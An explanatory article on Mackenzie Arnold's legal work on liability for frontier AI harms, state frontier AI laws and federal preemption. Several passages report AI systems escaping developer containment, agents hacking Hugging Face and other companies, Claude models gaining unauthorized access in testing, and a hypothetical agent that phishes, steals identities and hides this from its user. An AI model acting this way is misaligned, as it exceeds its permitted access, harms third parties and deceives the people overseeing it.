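# Mackenzie Arnold on tort law, state frontier AI bills and federal preemption

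## Arnold's career and the law behind his work

Mackenzie Arnold is a legal researcher who leads the US law and policy team at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank with hubs in Washington, DC, and Cambridge, England. His public work addresses three questions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models: who should pay when one causes harm, what state frontier AI laws such as California's and New York's should require, and how far federal law should displace state law. A moratorium proposed in Congress in 2025, for example, would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for a set period. The questions are connected because state courts made most of the law under which injured people collect compensation, so a federal statute that displaces state law may also determine whether a victim gets paid.

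### Career and institute

Arnold earned a degree in political science at Boston College, held a Fulbright grant in Ourense, Spain, and then went to Harvard Law School. He worked in public health law at a New York nonprofit and clerked for Judge Joseph A. Greenaway, Jr., of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. His staff profile, LawAI's *Mackenzie Arnold*, lists his research interests as liability, agency decision making and administrative law, which governs what public agencies may do and how.

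By November 2023 Arnold was Head of Strategy at the Legal Priorities Project, the organization that is now LawAI. He gave the Legal Priorities Project as his affiliation in his *Statement to the U.S. Senate* (Arnold, 2023), addressed to a forum on AI, privacy and liability. LawAI's own posting of the same text, *AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023), introduces him as "our Head of Strategy". According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, Christoph Winter, who is still its director, and Eric Martínez launched the project at Harvard Law School in 2019 to find the areas where legal research could do most good. The group looked at pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions before it narrowed its focus to AI and became LawAI.

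Arnold next became Director of US Policy, a title LawAI still used for him in April 2026. On August 24, 2026, he appeared as Managing Director of US Law & Policy on a panel about AI agents that had escaped their developers' containment. LawAI (2026) hosted the event with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

LawAI publishes legal research, advises governments, universities and companies, and trains newcomers to the field through fellowships and events. Arnold's team works on current American policy, a second works on EU law, and a third, Legal Frontiers, develops longer-range ideas such as AI agents that refuse to break the law. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it grew from 20 to 28 staff during 2025 and spent $5.1 million, about 71% of it on staff. Foundations and individual donors fund LawAI, which describes itself as independent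 and unaffiliated with any party.

The US team takes part in the debates it analyzes. It drafts model legislation, reviews proposed policy and briefs legislative staff. Its research covers the powers that regulators have or lack, the use of computing power as a basis for regulation, and liability and insurance. Much of this work is joint. Arnold, for example, wrote about the 2025 moratorium with Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow on his team. LawAI publishes posts with a notice that the opinions are the authors' own, so a colleague's article is poor evidence of what Arnold thinks.

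Arnold also served on an expert panel on the privacy risks of AI, a topic some way from his main subjects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, convened the panel online on January 13–15, 2025. Its 12 members came from federal agencies, universities, nongovernmental organizations and private industry. The panel identified 13 challenges. One is that evaluators can struggle to judge a model's performance without using sensitive data, and another is that removing such data to protect privacy can make the model perform worse.

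GAO then compared ten of the challenges with the AI guidance that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issues to federal agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concluded that the guidance fully addressed two of the ten and partially addressed the other eight. The report recommended that the budget office give agencies examples of known privacy risks and fill the remaining gaps through new guidance or more information sharing. These findings came from the panel and the auditors, and LawAI's own account, *Mackenzie Arnold Participates in GAO Panel on AI Privacy Risks* (2026), does not attribute any particular point to Arnold.

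### Negligence

Tort law is the mostly judge-made state law that requires a person who wrongfully harms another to pay compensation. According to *Introduction to Tort Law*, a Congressional Research Service (2023) briefing for members of Congress, it has at least three purposes: compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. The most common kind of claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care.

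A crash in Key Largo, Florida, illustrates the parts of such a claim. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and looked for it on the floor. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles per hour. It rammed a parked Chevrolet Tahoe while a young couple stood next to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The woman, 22, died, and her boyfriend was severely injured. In August 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

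Under ordinary negligence law, the couple would have to prove four things against each defendant, though the lawyers may have pleaded other claims.

**Duty** means that the defendant owed the victim an obligation of care. This is usually easy to show for physical injury, because tort law puts everyone under a general duty to take reasonable care not to hurt other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that this duty does not come from a contract. A company owes it to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so a bystander who never bought the product or accepted its terms of use can still sue.

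**Breach.** The defendant must have fallen short of that duty. McGee clearly did, since he stopped watching the road. A manufacturer's breach is harder to judge because the court has to work out what a reasonably careful company would have done about drivers who trust the system too much. Judges and juries draw on precedent and expert opinion. They also give great weight to industry practice, so a company will have difficulty defending its decision to skip a precaution that its competitors routinely take.

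**Causation** has two parts. The injury must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two must be direct enough for the defendant to be held legally responsible. The second part, which lawyers call proximate cause, depends largely on whether the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury. Tesla based its defense in the Key Largo case on causation. It blamed McGee and argued that no driver-assistance system of Autopilot's class could have prevented the crash.

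The jury accepted part of this. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), it found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, though McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. An accident can have more than one legal cause, and a user's carelessness does not automatically clear the company that made the product. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, but the victims here were bystanders. That mattered a good deal, because a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla in most states.

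The victim must have suffered **damage**, meaning an injury that the law recognizes. Death and broken bones qualify. Courts are more reluctant to recognize purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost revenue. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that some feared AI harms, such as election interference, do not easily translate into physical injury or property damage to anyone. A negligence suit is of little use against such harms, even if the developer was careless.

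Most of this is familiar when the product is a car, but the second half of causation is difficult with a general-purpose AI model. If a model does something its developer neither intended nor predicted, or a criminal uses it to attack a stranger, a court might call the injury foreseeable because so many experts have warned of such things, or it might not. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on companies that develop such models. They describe foreseeability as a flexible concept that judges sometimes bend when liability seems unfair to them.

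### Strict liability

Strict liability is liability for harm caused even if the defendant took reasonable care. The victim does not have to prove breach but must still show an injury and that the defendant caused it. In practice, the rule differs from negligence when a company causes an accident despite taking every reasonable precaution. The victim would bear that loss under negligence, but strict liability makes the company pay, which gives it a reason to look for precautions beyond those a court would have required.

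Courts apply strict liability in a few settings, including abnormally dangerous activities such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. Judges consider how large the risk is, how much of it reasonable care would remove, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is in the community. Van der Merwe and colleagues think building frontier models could conceivably meet the test, because only a handful of firms do it and the risks may prove unusually large. They would not count on it, however, because courts seldom add to the list and typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this basis once the dangerous object has left its control.

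The other important setting is products liability, where the victim must prove that a commercial seller sold a product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove that the seller was careless. One reason courts give for this rule, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a business can often bear the loss, or insure against it, better than the person it injured. The label "strict" is somewhat overstated, because products liability mixes strict and negligence-like standards in proportions that differ from state to state.

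A product liability claim over AI must also first show that the AI is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues surveyed the limited case law and found that courts most often don't treat software as a product unless it comes inside a physical object. Under that rule, a car with Autopilot counts as a product, but a chatbot on a website may not.

### Liability and regulation

Tort liability arises after somebody gets hurt. With regulation, a legislature or agency sets duties in advance and can enforce them whether or not any harm follows. Lawyers call regulation *ex ante* and liability *ex post*. In the Key Largo example, a regulator might have told carmakers beforehand how closely an assistance system must check that the driver is watching the road, and fined a company that ignored the rule even if its cars never hit anyone. The fine would go to the government, whereas damages go to the victim.

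Liability and regulation overlap in practice. The prospect of a lawsuit changes behavior before any harm occurs, and LawAI says liability encourages the development of professional standards and safety procedures. Regulation also affects lawsuits. If a company has broken a safety statute meant to prevent the kind of harm it caused, a court will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Obeying the statute gives weaker protection because, unless the legislature has provided otherwise, courts generally expect a careful company to comply and may still ask whether it should have done more.

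Regulation and tort liability each have weaknesses that the other partly covers. A regulator may know less about the technology than the companies it oversees, may fall behind as the technology changes, or may come under the industry's influence. Courts decide each case on the facts of an actual accident, and they are harder for an industry to influence because there are so many of them. But victims can collect no more than the defendant is able to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit does less to deter a company whose worst possible accident would bankrupt it many times over.

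Lawsuits are also slow. A federal judge refused to overturn the Key Largo verdict almost seven years after the crash, and Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that Tesla was expected to appeal. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that anyone forced to choose between tort law and regulation should probably choose regulation. They would prefer both, with tort law filling the gap until adequate regulation exists and supporting it afterwards. Their view seems right, at least for harms large enough to ruin the company that causes them.

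### State law and federal preemption

Tort law is mainly state law for historical reasons. Judges built it up through individual cases, as common law, and state legislatures and Congress began to amend it by statute only later. There are accordingly 50 related but separate bodies of American tort law. They can differ sharply on a point that matters for AI, as they already do on whether a gun manufacturer is liable for a mass shooting. (A federal court in Miami heard the Tesla case, but that does not make the law federal. Federal courts apply state tort law when citizens of different states sue one another.)

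Congress can change this arrangement only by using the powers that the Constitution lists, so a federal tort statute needs a basis such as the power to regulate interstate commerce. Where Congress has the power to act, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption, and *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) describes two general ways it happens.

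Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation states that it displaces state law. How much state law it displaces depends on the wording. A clause might displace all state laws "related to" a subject, or only state requirements that add to or differ from the federal ones. Implied preemption needs no such clause, because courts infer it from the structure and purpose of the federal law. They may find that federal regulation fills a whole field, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety. They may also find a conflict, either because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

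People who favor broad preemption argue that companies selling to a national market need one set of rules, and that federal agencies have the expertise to write them. Opponents value the chance for states to experiment, and point out that state tort law compensates people whose injuries no regulator foresaw. They particularly worry about AI because preemption can remove state law without replacing it. If Congress displaced state tort claims against the makers of an AI system and created no federal claim, a bystander in the position of the Key Largo couple could sue only the careless user.

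Congress can guard against that result with a savings clause, which states that a federal law leaves specified state laws or remedies in force. Congress has to draft the clause carefully, because courts may find preemption that the text does not spell out. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) gives the example of *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000). In that case, the Supreme Court held that the preemption clause in a federal car-safety statute did not expressly displace state common law claims about car safety, but that the statute and its regulations displaced the claims by implication.

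## Tort liability for harm caused by frontier AI

Arnold's fullest public discussion of AI liability is his November 2023 statement to the Senate forum. He expected existing tort law to work well in many cases but to struggle when a criminal misuses a model, when a model does something nobody foresaw, and when the easiest company to sue is a small one that had little control over the model. He asked Congress to act because courts rule only on the cases before them and may respond slowly.

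### Criminal misuse

In a hypothetical case, a man uses an AI system to shut down a city's water supply, and 10,000 residents lose $200,000 each, or $2 billion in total. The attacker has $50,000. He reached the model through a deployer (a company that builds products on another firm's model). The deployer has $20 million, and the developer that trained the model has $5 billion.

The attacker is liable, but he has only enough money to pay each resident $5. The prospect of a lawsuit probably would not have stopped him either, because, as Arnold observes, liability is too weak to deter people who know they are breaking the law. The developer has the money to pay and could have made the attack harder, but a claim against it may fail on causation. A court may treat the attacker's crime, or his changes to the model, as an intervening cause, meaning a later act that breaks the legal link between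 the developer's conduct and the injury. Breach is also uncertain because the law is unclear about what a developer must do to secure its model.

Arnold's main remedy is to make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. He points out that Congress has already created strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment. Under strict liability, the residents would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove causation. The statute would therefore need to provide that the attacker's crime does not break the chain of causation, though Arnold does not spell this out. Without that provision, the rule would cover very little, because an attack on a water system is nearly always a deliberate crime. If the statute included it, the residents could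 recover the full $2 billion and the developer would have $3 billion left.

Arnold was less certain about model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can strip out the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. He asked Congress to consider either strict liability for the malicious use of stolen or openly published weights, or a duty to keep weights secure. He acknowledged that open publication is a major source of innovation. He also acknowledged that a rule against losing weights to thieves might encourage companies to publish them, since "what has been published openly can't be stolen." He suggested limiting strict liability to the largest developers, or letting companies apply for a safe harbor, which would shield them if they met stated conditions. At a minimum, he wanted leading developers to have security duties that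 a qualified agency could update.

Arnold also proposed duties to test models for capabilities that criminals could use and to build safeguards that users cannot easily remove. These duties would help the residents even without strict liability. If the developer had never tested whether its model could help plan an attack on a water system, the residents could point to a specific duty that it broke.

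Dean Ball, a policy researcher, would instead limit some developers' tort liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability for their customers' misuse of their models. Ball is concerned about innovation, and in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), he argues that innovative technologies have often had limited exposure to tort claims, citing waivers for COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and cell towers.

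If Ball's protection covered the water attack, the residents could collect at most $20.05 million from the attacker and the deployer, or about $2,005 per resident. That might be a fair trade if certification prevented enough attacks, but certification has no track record to judge by.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan raises a different objection to strict liability. He argues that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind frontier AI, bring large benefits to people other than the developer. A developer that must pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may withhold useful functions. A tool for finding software flaws, for example, can help a water utility as well as its attacker. Under negligence law, courts can consider those benefits when deciding what care was reasonable. The objection is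 weaker against Arnold's proposal than against strict liability for AI in general, because he would apply strict liability only to specified harms. It still partly applies, since the capabilities most useful for defending infrastructure may also be the most useful for attacking it.

### Unforeseen model behavior

Even when no criminal is involved, a negligence claim can fail on foreseeability because the developer may not have known about the capability that caused the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about autonomous AI agents on LawAI's website, argues that reform is most urgent at the duty stage. It recommends clear rules favoring plaintiffs on duty, with courts still examining the facts closely when they decide breach and proximate cause.

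Arnold would have Congress write developers' duties on the assumption that models will sometimes behave unexpectedly. Developers would have to test for emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear without being planned. After release, they would have to monitor their models, report harm, and fix or withdraw a model that posed a continuing risk. Congress would require more precautions in advance where damage is hard to undo, as when a model disrupts the financial system, and would otherwise encourage fast detection and repair. A developer with a legal duty to look for dangerous behavior would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to expect any.

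Arnold would go further and impose strict liability when a model copies itself out of its developer's control, alters itself, spreads or pursues goals of its own. He called "the model did it" an untenable defense. Some torts require intent, which a court may not be willing to find in software. In those cases, he wanted the law to impute liability to a responsible person or company.

In 2023 Arnold wrote that existing systems had not shown such qualities, but some now have. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, and Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies. Developers will struggle to argue that the next break-in was unforeseeable, but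 the victim would still have to show what the developer should have done differently.

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar and Arnold's co-author on later work, gives an example of how hard that can be. In *The case for AI liability* (Weil 2025), a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this from the user. The user was careful, and the victims may be unable to identify a precaution by the developer that would have prevented the theft.

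Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for such cases. The developer would be liable if a human would commit a tort by doing what the AI did, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct. The bill would also presume that the AI had whatever state of mind a court would infer in a human who acted the same way, though the defendant could rebut this. The bill is one way to draft the imputed liability that Arnold asked for, but the proposal is Weil's.

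Ramakrishnan prefers to adapt negligence. Under his malfunction doctrine, a victim who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Either version would help victims who cannot find an expert willing to testify against a leading developer. Unlike Arnold's rule, both would still let a developer win by showing it had taken reasonable care.

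Ramakrishnan would also widen the duty of care. Negligence law seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm, so a consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent may recover nothing. Weil's phishing victims could face the same obstacle. Ramakrishnan would let such victims sue when a careless developer releases an agent whose conduct closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense to civil liability. Arnold called that defense untenable, but barring it does not create strict liability. A Californian suing for negligence after an AI agent stole their identity would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

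### Which company pays

The residents in the water example may know who deployed the system but little about how it was built. Arnold expected victims to first sue the companies closest to the harm, even though those companies often have less money and less ability to prevent it. He warned that this would concentrate power in the large developers and weaken their incentives for safety.

He therefore recommended joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties. Under the alternative, each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the blame to the attacker, 10% to the deployer and 30% to the developer. Leaving out legal costs and insurance, the residents would recover the following amounts.

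| Who is liable | Total recovery | Share of loss | Per resident |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacker only | $50,000 | 0.0025% | $5 |
| Attacker and deployer, each for the whole loss | $20.05 million | 1% | $2,005 |
| All three, each for its own share | $620.05 million | 31% | $62,005 |
| All three, jointly and severally | $2 billion | 100% | $200,000 |

Nearly all the money in either of the last two rows comes from adding the developer. Joint and several liability then more than triples what the residents receive, because the developer has to cover the shares that the attacker and deployer cannot pay. Even if the developer recovered every dollar the other two had, it would bear about $1.98 billion of the loss despite having only 30% of the blame. Arnold expected well-resourced companies to bargain among themselves toward a fair allocation, but there is little to bargain over when the other parties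 cannot pay their shares.

A contract can undo some of this through indemnification, in which one party agrees to bear another's liability. Arnold feared that developers of highly desirable models would use their bargaining power to push liability onto smaller companies. Indemnities weaken a developer's incentives most in ordinary accidents. After a $15 million accident, the deployer could reimburse the developer in full, and the developer would lose nothing. After the $2 billion attack, the developer could recover no more than the deployer's $20 million.

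Arnold wanted Congress to limit clauses that help the wealthiest companies avoid the costs of their products, but still let those companies indemnify their users. LawAI placed a milder summary above Arnold's text, asking Congress to "consider some limitations".

Arnold's last proposal for allocating costs was to declare that AI systems are products. Products liability applies throughout the supply chain and focuses courts on how much safety was technically feasible. He conceded that it works less well for defects that emerge after a system is deployed or altered.

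The majority rule is that software is not a product, but Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided the question. A federal court in Florida came close to deciding it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the court let several claims proceed, based partly on allegations about the product's design, but did not resolve the merits. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle.

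Even a clear ruling would leave gaps. Ramakrishnan notes that products liability generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover harm from stolen weights, many open releases or a developer's internal use of a model. For example, Hugging Face might have no products liability claim over its break-in because unreleased models were involved. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence handles the full range of cases better. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would instead make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault.

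Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the federal AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as in committee. The bill overlaps with some of Arnold's proposals, though this is not evidence that he influenced it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*, it would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring products liability claims under federal law. It would displace state law only where the two conflict. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that states could keep or enact stronger protections consistent with the bill's principles.

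The bill treats the supply chain differently from Arnold's plan. Victims could sue the developer, the deployer or both if each contributed to the harm, as Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* explains. But being able to sue both companies does not by itself let a victim collect the whole loss from either. Deployers would be liable mainly for substantially modifying a system or intentionally misusing it. They could also ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). In the water example, the $20 million company could be dismissed while the $5 billion one remained a defendant, which is close to the result Arnold wanted.

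### The 2025 comments with Gabriel Weil

Arnold returned to liability in April 2025, while a working group convened at Governor Gavin Newsom's request was drafting a report on frontier AI policy in California. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) complained that the group had written little about liability in its draft and seemed skeptical of it.

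Weil had already made a similar case alone in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), an article in the online publication *Lawfare*. It replied to the article by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who gave tort law a supporting role. Arnold wrote neither article.

The comments argue that liability suits a field in which experts disagree about the risks. Regulation imposes its costs in advance, so lawmakers must first agree that a danger is serious and know which precautions to require. Liability costs a company little unless the harm occurs, in which case it can cost a great deal. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows the technology best, and lets courts judge that choice using the facts of an actual accident. Weil and Arnold think the case is strongest for extreme risks and for harm to third parties, who have no contract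 with the company and so cannot bargain with it over safety.

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that it is too early to rely heavily on tort law because norms are still forming and the technology is poorly understood. He warns that judges without technical expertise could steer AI development in unintended ways, and that differing state rules would burden small companies more than large ones, which already have compliance teams.

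Weil replied that strict liability does not require companies to follow different procedures in each state, and gives them the same reason everywhere to avoid causing harm. This is a good answer on compliance costs but a weaker one on expertise, because a judge or jury would still have to decide whether an AI system caused the injury. Damages could also vary from state to state.

The working group's draft suggested that insurance could give companies an incentive to protect the public. Weil and Arnold replied that this works only if the companies expect to be liable. A developer that will never have to pay the people its model harms has no reason to insure against their losses. Requiring it to buy a policy anyway would not solve the problem, because the insurer would base the premium on the claims it expected to pay, not on the harm the model might do.

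**Safe harbors.** Weil and Arnold also opposed broad safe harbors for companies that publish safety information or submit to outside evaluation. Frazier gives the related example of California's SB 813, which proposed shielding developers from liability if they complied with third-party standards. Ball's certification plan is another example. A company can already cite good practices in court as evidence of reasonable care. If those practices guaranteed immunity, the company would have much less reason to take precautions that the rules left out, and nobody yet knows which precautions work.

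The safe harbor that Arnold suggested in 2023 would have been an exception to a new strict liability rule for stolen or published weights. The 2025 comments oppose removing existing tort law, so the two positions do not conflict.

Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes those who burn fossil fuels pay for the damage they cause. They argue that safety reports would not be enough to give AI companies the right incentives, just as decades of reasonably clear climate science were not enough for fossil fuel companies. A tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance, but they expect that courts will generally be able to trace a harm to a particular system and make the responsible company pay for it.

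The analogy fails for the largest disasters. A carbon price applies to every ton, while a developer pays damages only if harm occurs, the victims win and the company still has money. If the water attack had caused $20 billion in damage, the residents would have recovered about a quarter of it, and the developer would have lost $5 billion, no more than in a disaster a quarter of the size. The comments refer readers to a separate framework by Weil that accounts for uninsurable risks.

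Ramakrishnan adds that liability could make matters worse. A developer facing a ruinous judgment might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models, and much of what society knows about those dangers comes from the companies. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for or disclose harm, but doubts that any change to liability would be enough and calls regulation in advance "urgently required". Arnold's 2023 duties to test, monitor and report would partly address this concern. They would also produce evidence that plaintiffs could use against companies, so an agency would probably have to check compliance.

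To limit excessive litigation, Weil and Arnold would allow "wide latitude" for contracts that waive or divide liability among developers, users and the companies between them, except for third-party harm. They also expect less litigation over extreme risks, where claims would be rare and clear. Arnold and Sarah Bernardo, in their scoping comments in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), likewise describe lawsuits as much rarer in frontier model development "absent grievous harms".

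Wide latitude is hard to reconcile with Arnold's 2023 call to limit indemnification. The exception may mean only that a contract between two companies cannot take away the residents' right to sue. In that case, the developer could still pay the residents and then collect from the deployer, which is what Arnold had wanted to restrict. If the exception also stops companies from shifting the cost of third-party harm among themselves, the 2023 limit would still apply to that harm, where it matters most. The narrower reading is more likely because the comments elsewhere approve of allocating liability costs through indemnification.

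The conflict is clearer when the deployer itself suffers the loss. The 2025 comments would generally let the deployer waive its claim by contract, relying on greater transparency to make such bargains efficient. But in 2023 Arnold worried about bargaining power, and a small company may have to accept a bad term even if it understands it. The AI LEAD Act is stricter than the 2025 comments on this point. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, it would make terms between a developer and a deployer unenforceable if they waived rights or unreasonably limited liability for harm caused by an AI system.

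## What state frontier AI laws should require

The AI LEAD Act is still in committee, but California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. California's legislature approved SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 rewrote much of it to resemble SB 53. Arnold has written about which models such laws should cover, how they should protect whistleblowers and what companies should have to report. He has written less about whether a state should set a standard of care for building models, as SB 1047 would have done.

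### SB 1047's duty of care

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required annual independent audits.

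To decide whether a developer had been careful, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, whether it followed the protocol and how its practices compared with its competitors'. Judges ask similar questions in ordinary negligence cases. The main difference is that the state could have acted before anyone got hurt.

Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaching these duties. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. In the earlier example of a $2 billion attack on a water supply, if the computation had cost $100 million, a careless developer would have owed a penalty of at most $10 million for a first violation, or 0.5% of the loss. The attorney general could also have sought damages,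 but residents would still have needed an ordinary tort claim to sue for themselves.

Arnold's 2025 comments on SB 1047 concern its definitions, not its liability rules, but parts of the bill resemble his 2023 proposals. The bill would have imposed security duties on leading developers and voided contract terms that shifted liability for a violation onto customers in exchange for access to a model. It did not include strict liability, his main proposed remedy for criminal misuse.

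Weil's case for strict liability implies a broader criticism of the bill, because under a reasonable-care rule victims bear the loss when a careful developer's model causes a disaster. Weil applies this reasoning to AI more widely than Arnold did in 2023.

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He said it singled out models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He then convened the working group whose draft report Arnold and his co-authors commented on.

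SB 53 dropped the duty of reasonable care. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments removed that prohibition. Neither law gives victims a new right to sue. Holding companies to their own frameworks also has the drawback that a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

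### Which models a law covers

Legislators cannot directly gauge how dangerous a model is, so they need a proxy. All three measures use a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model, and set it at 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion). SB 1047 also required that the computation cost more than $100 million.

California's working group favored this approach in its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group thought compute thresholds might be the "most attractive option". It cautioned against thresholds based on features of the developer, such as the number of employees, because these could miss important companies. SB 53 uses both kinds of threshold.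 Any developer that crosses the compute threshold has some duties, but the framework requirement and the civil penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could therefore train a frontier model and face no civil penalty.

In their April 2025 comments, Arnold and Sarah Bernardo had also preferred compute thresholds, at least for now. They argued that training computation correlates strongly with advanced capabilities, is hard to disguise, and usually lets a company know well in advance whether a law will apply to it. They acknowledged that it measures risk less directly than a model's capabilities do, and that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can produce similar performance with much less computation. They recommended using compute as a first filter, followed by tests of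 what the model can do.

They also thought legislators argue too much about the threshold. If the worry is that a law will burden startups, exempting startups solves the problem more directly than raising the threshold. They listed small businesses, open-source developers and providers of low-cost, high-volume services as other candidates for exemption. A law could also give smaller companies lighter duties, or exempt a model that had been in use for months without adding to the risk in question. They judged current open-source systems "clearly net-positive" but wanted regulators to be able to narrow that exemption later if they could show that such systems materially increased a specific risk.

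Their strongest recommendation was to keep the definitions up to date. They expected that a law with outdated definitions would cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or both. They recognized three obstacles: companies dislike unpredictable changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend its own reach, and state agencies may lack expertise. They proposed that a competent, adequately funded body review the definitions on a fixed schedule. They also suggested a purpose clause to limit that body's power, for example by confining updates to models that are among the most advanced in at least one domain.

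Arnold and Bernardo criticized SB 1047 for lacking any updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation. That is true of the bill's $100 million cost requirement, but the final text required California's Government Operations Agency to revise the compute thresholds by regulation by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models.

SB 53's definitions are harder to update than those in the bill Newsom vetoed. California's Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. The amended RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. That may help with details, but an agency ordinarily cannot use general rulemaking power to change a number written into the statute.

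The 10²⁶ threshold is already a problem. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and other later training, and McCandlish's figure includes them too, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

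Anthropic almost certainly remains subject to SB 53. A developer qualifies once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and McCandlish's "most" implies that some Claude models exceeded it. But many of the law's duties apply model by model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report incidents involving its frontier models. SB 53 only encourages it to report incidents involving smaller models. Anthropic could therefore release one of the world's most capable models without SB 53 requiring a transparency report on it. SB 53 would not cover a competitor that matched Claude without ever crossing the threshold.

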